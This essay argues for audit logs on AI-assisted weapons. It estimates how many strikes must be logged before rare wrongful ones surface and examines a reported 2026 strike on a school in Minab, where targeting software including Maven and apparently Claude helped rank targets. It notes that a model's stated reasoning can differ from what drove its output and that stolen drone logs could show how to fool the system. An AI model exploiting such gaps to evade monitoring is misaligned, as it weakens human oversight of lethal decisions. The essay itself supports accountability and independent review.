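The main use of audit records for autonomous weapons is to justify withdrawing a system before it makes another mistake, though building that case may take a long time if mistakes are rare. The records cannot stop the attacks they describe, so *Defensible Design for OpenClaw* (2026), which concerns AI agents that can use other software, treats them as a complement to preventive controls.

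Suppose one attack in 1,000 is wrongful. The chance that 3,000 attacks include at least one such case is:

1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

An army would therefore need to log about 3,000 attacks to be reasonably sure of recording at least one wrongful attack. On average, that many attacks would include three wrongful ones. If the army's leaders wanted to see at least two wrongful attacks before grounding the weapon, they would need to log about 4,700 attacks to be equally sure of recording them.

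Someone also has to recognise that an attack was wrongful. If reviewers recognise only one wrongful attack in five, the army needs about 15,000 attacks, about 15 of them wrongful. Reviewers can easily miss that many when the only evidence is a video that ends at impact. Larry Lewis, who used to advise the Pentagon on reducing civilian harm, says in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) that the biggest risk lies in "whether anyone checks the answer afterwards".

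A fast campaign produces the data sooner but leaves less time to check it. Manson and Chang report in *Don't know if Claude AI used in strike at Iran school* that US forces struck 13,000 targets in Iran between 28 February and 6 April 2026. At that rate, 3,000 attacks would take just over a week, and reviewers would have to judge about 350 a day to keep up.

An army can shorten the delay by also logging the attacks that people prevented. Suppose the software wrongly proposes a target once in 100 times, and officers reject nine out of ten of the wrong proposals. About one attack in 1,000 is still wrongful, but a log of about 300 proposals has a 95% chance of including a wrong one. This works only if officers record why they rejected a proposal, which is hard for someone who receives 50 a minute.

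The log becomes much more useful once someone has found the first mistake. If investigators learn that a particular software version mistakes buses with roof racks for troop carriers, they can search the log for every attack in which that version detected something similar. A single confirmed mistake with a clear cause may be a better reason to ground a weapon than a statistical estimate.

### Logs that burn, and logs that don't explain

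A one-way attack drone destroys any recorder on board when it explodes. The pilot's control station can keep the video it receives, but if jamming cuts the link, the recording ends just as the software takes over. A crash-proof recorder would add weight and cost to a cheap drone, and someone would have to retrieve it from enemy territory before the enemy did. It may be more practical for the drone to send a brief summary of its target, position and confidence score whenever it finds a gap in the jamming.

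Missing logs also make the remaining ones unrepresentative. Drones lose contact most often under heavy jamming, when false position readings and outdated orders are more likely. An army that studied only complete records would probably conclude that its drones were safer than they were.

Armies have good reason to keep these records secret. *Authorization Architectures* points out that a complete log is a valuable target for attackers. An enemy who obtained a drone's log could learn what the drone looks for, how to fool it and how long it waits for a signal.

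Even a complete log does not explain a neural network's decision. It may show that the software classified an object as a troop carrier with 93% confidence, but not which features of the image led to that classification. Zampaglione, Fukai Sanchez and Castro (2026), in *The Governance Of AI-Driven Systems For The Military*, warn that complex systems can behave in ways that are "not readily explainable", which makes it harder to assign responsibility. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls for developers to log AI agents' reasoning too, including the plans they rejected. This should help investigators, though a model's written reasoning does not always match what produced its answer.

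Engineers can learn more by rerunning the decision. If the log includes the original inputs, the software version and any random values the software used, they can reproduce the mistake and then change one thing at a time, for example by removing the roof rack from the image. They can then find out which features of the image led to the mistake, though they may still not understand how the network works.

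### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, two American Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, next to a Revolutionary Guard naval base. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). Iranian state media put the toll at 168 children and 14 teachers.

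The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* points out that the reporting does not establish that an AI system decided by itself to attack the school. Commanders approved the target, but software helped present it to them. The Pentagon's databases still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility, and planners loaded it into Maven, Palantir's targeting platform, which returned it as a recommended target for the first day. With Maven, work that had once taken staff hours took several minutes.

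The US government already had records that could have prevented the strike on the school. By 2017, satellite images showed walls and entrances separating the school from the base. An analyst noticed changes as early as 2019 and logged them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database. CNN later reported that the Pentagon's software also displayed alerts that its intelligence needed rechecking, and that commanders set them aside to move quickly (Aydogan, 2026, *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran*).

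Officials involved in the Pentagon's inquiry emphasized the software more. They told Bloomberg, in an article that the Los Angeles Times carried, that some staff relied too much on Maven and expected it to flag outdated information. Both accounts come from anonymous sources, and both could be true, since staff may have trusted Maven while their superiors dismissed warnings from the databases. The officials also blamed compressed planning and staff cuts. Central Command's team for preventing civilian harm had shrunk from ten people to one, and nobody from it reviewed the site.

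Palantir said that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. It has since added a check to Maven for inconsistencies in the intelligence behind a target. NDTV reports that some targeting experts would also like automatic comparisons with public sites such as Google Maps. Such comparisons might well have flagged the school in Minab, which had its own website.

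Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (2026) reported that Claude, running inside Maven, ranked targets and drafted legal justifications for strikes. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Manson and Chang that he didn't know what role Claude or any other AI had played in the school strike. He said the use had not violated Anthropic's policies and that a human makes the final decision. He may be right, but he was describing a principle rather than a record of what happened.

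Some Pentagon staff knew within hours that the United States was responsible. The formal inquiry began in March, and by September officials said it had been nearly complete for several months. The Pentagon had not released the findings by 26 November, according to O'Connor. Investigators seem to have reconstructed much of what happened, so secrecy is probably a bigger obstacle here than missing data. Without the findings, outsiders can't judge whether Palantir's new check fixes the fault or whether the Pentagon should have suspended part of Maven.

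### Who should see the records?

Governments have a duty to investigate violations of the laws of war by their own forces, as Human Rights Watch (2026) noted after the strike. The Pentagon is therefore right to investigate itself, but it also controls the evidence and decides what to publish. Its suppliers can't investigate in its place, because Anthropic has no access to the records and the Palantir staff inside Central Command's headquarters are there to keep the software running.

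A UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime by launching indiscriminate attacks, including the one on the school. It called for independent investigations (Global Issues' *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians*, 2026). Investigators can learn from public satellite images that the building was a school, but they need the military's logs to find out who saw which warning and who dismissed it.

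The most realistic arrangement is probably an inspector with a security clearance who works outside the chain of command and can read the logs without the unit's permission. The inspector would regularly receive copies of the latest hashes, so that nobody could alter the records unnoticed while lawyers argued over access. *Agent Flight Recorder* partly solves the secrecy problem by encrypting entries by default and letting the owner disclose them one at a time. An inspector could show a parliamentary committee the entry recording that an officer dismissed an alert, but withhold the satellite image behind it. The committee would still have to trust the inspector not to disclose a misleading selection.

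Several proposals would make reviews compulsory, such as Sahoo's, which would require one whenever the control quality score falls below 0.6. That trigger could miss a case like Minab, where people may follow the system's recommendation without any sign that they are losing control of it. Random checks would also take too long to catch rare mistakes. If one attack in 1,000 were wrongful, an inspector who examined one attack in ten would have to wait for about 30,000 attacks to have a 95% chance of examining a wrongful one, compared with 3,000 if every attack were examined. A credible report from outside the military that civilians were killed should therefore be enough to start a review.

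A review also needs a deadline, with consequences if it is missed. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* cites a July CNN report that the US military had delayed an intelligence review connected with the Minab strike. One solution would be for a system's approval to lapse if reviewers have not reported within, say, 30 days of a serious incident.

An enemy might then invent incidents to get a useful weapon suspended. The inspector would have to check quickly whether a report was plausible, and suspend only the use in question. After Minab, that could have meant barring strikes on fixed sites until someone had rechecked the records on those sites, while commanders went on using Maven to track missile launchers.
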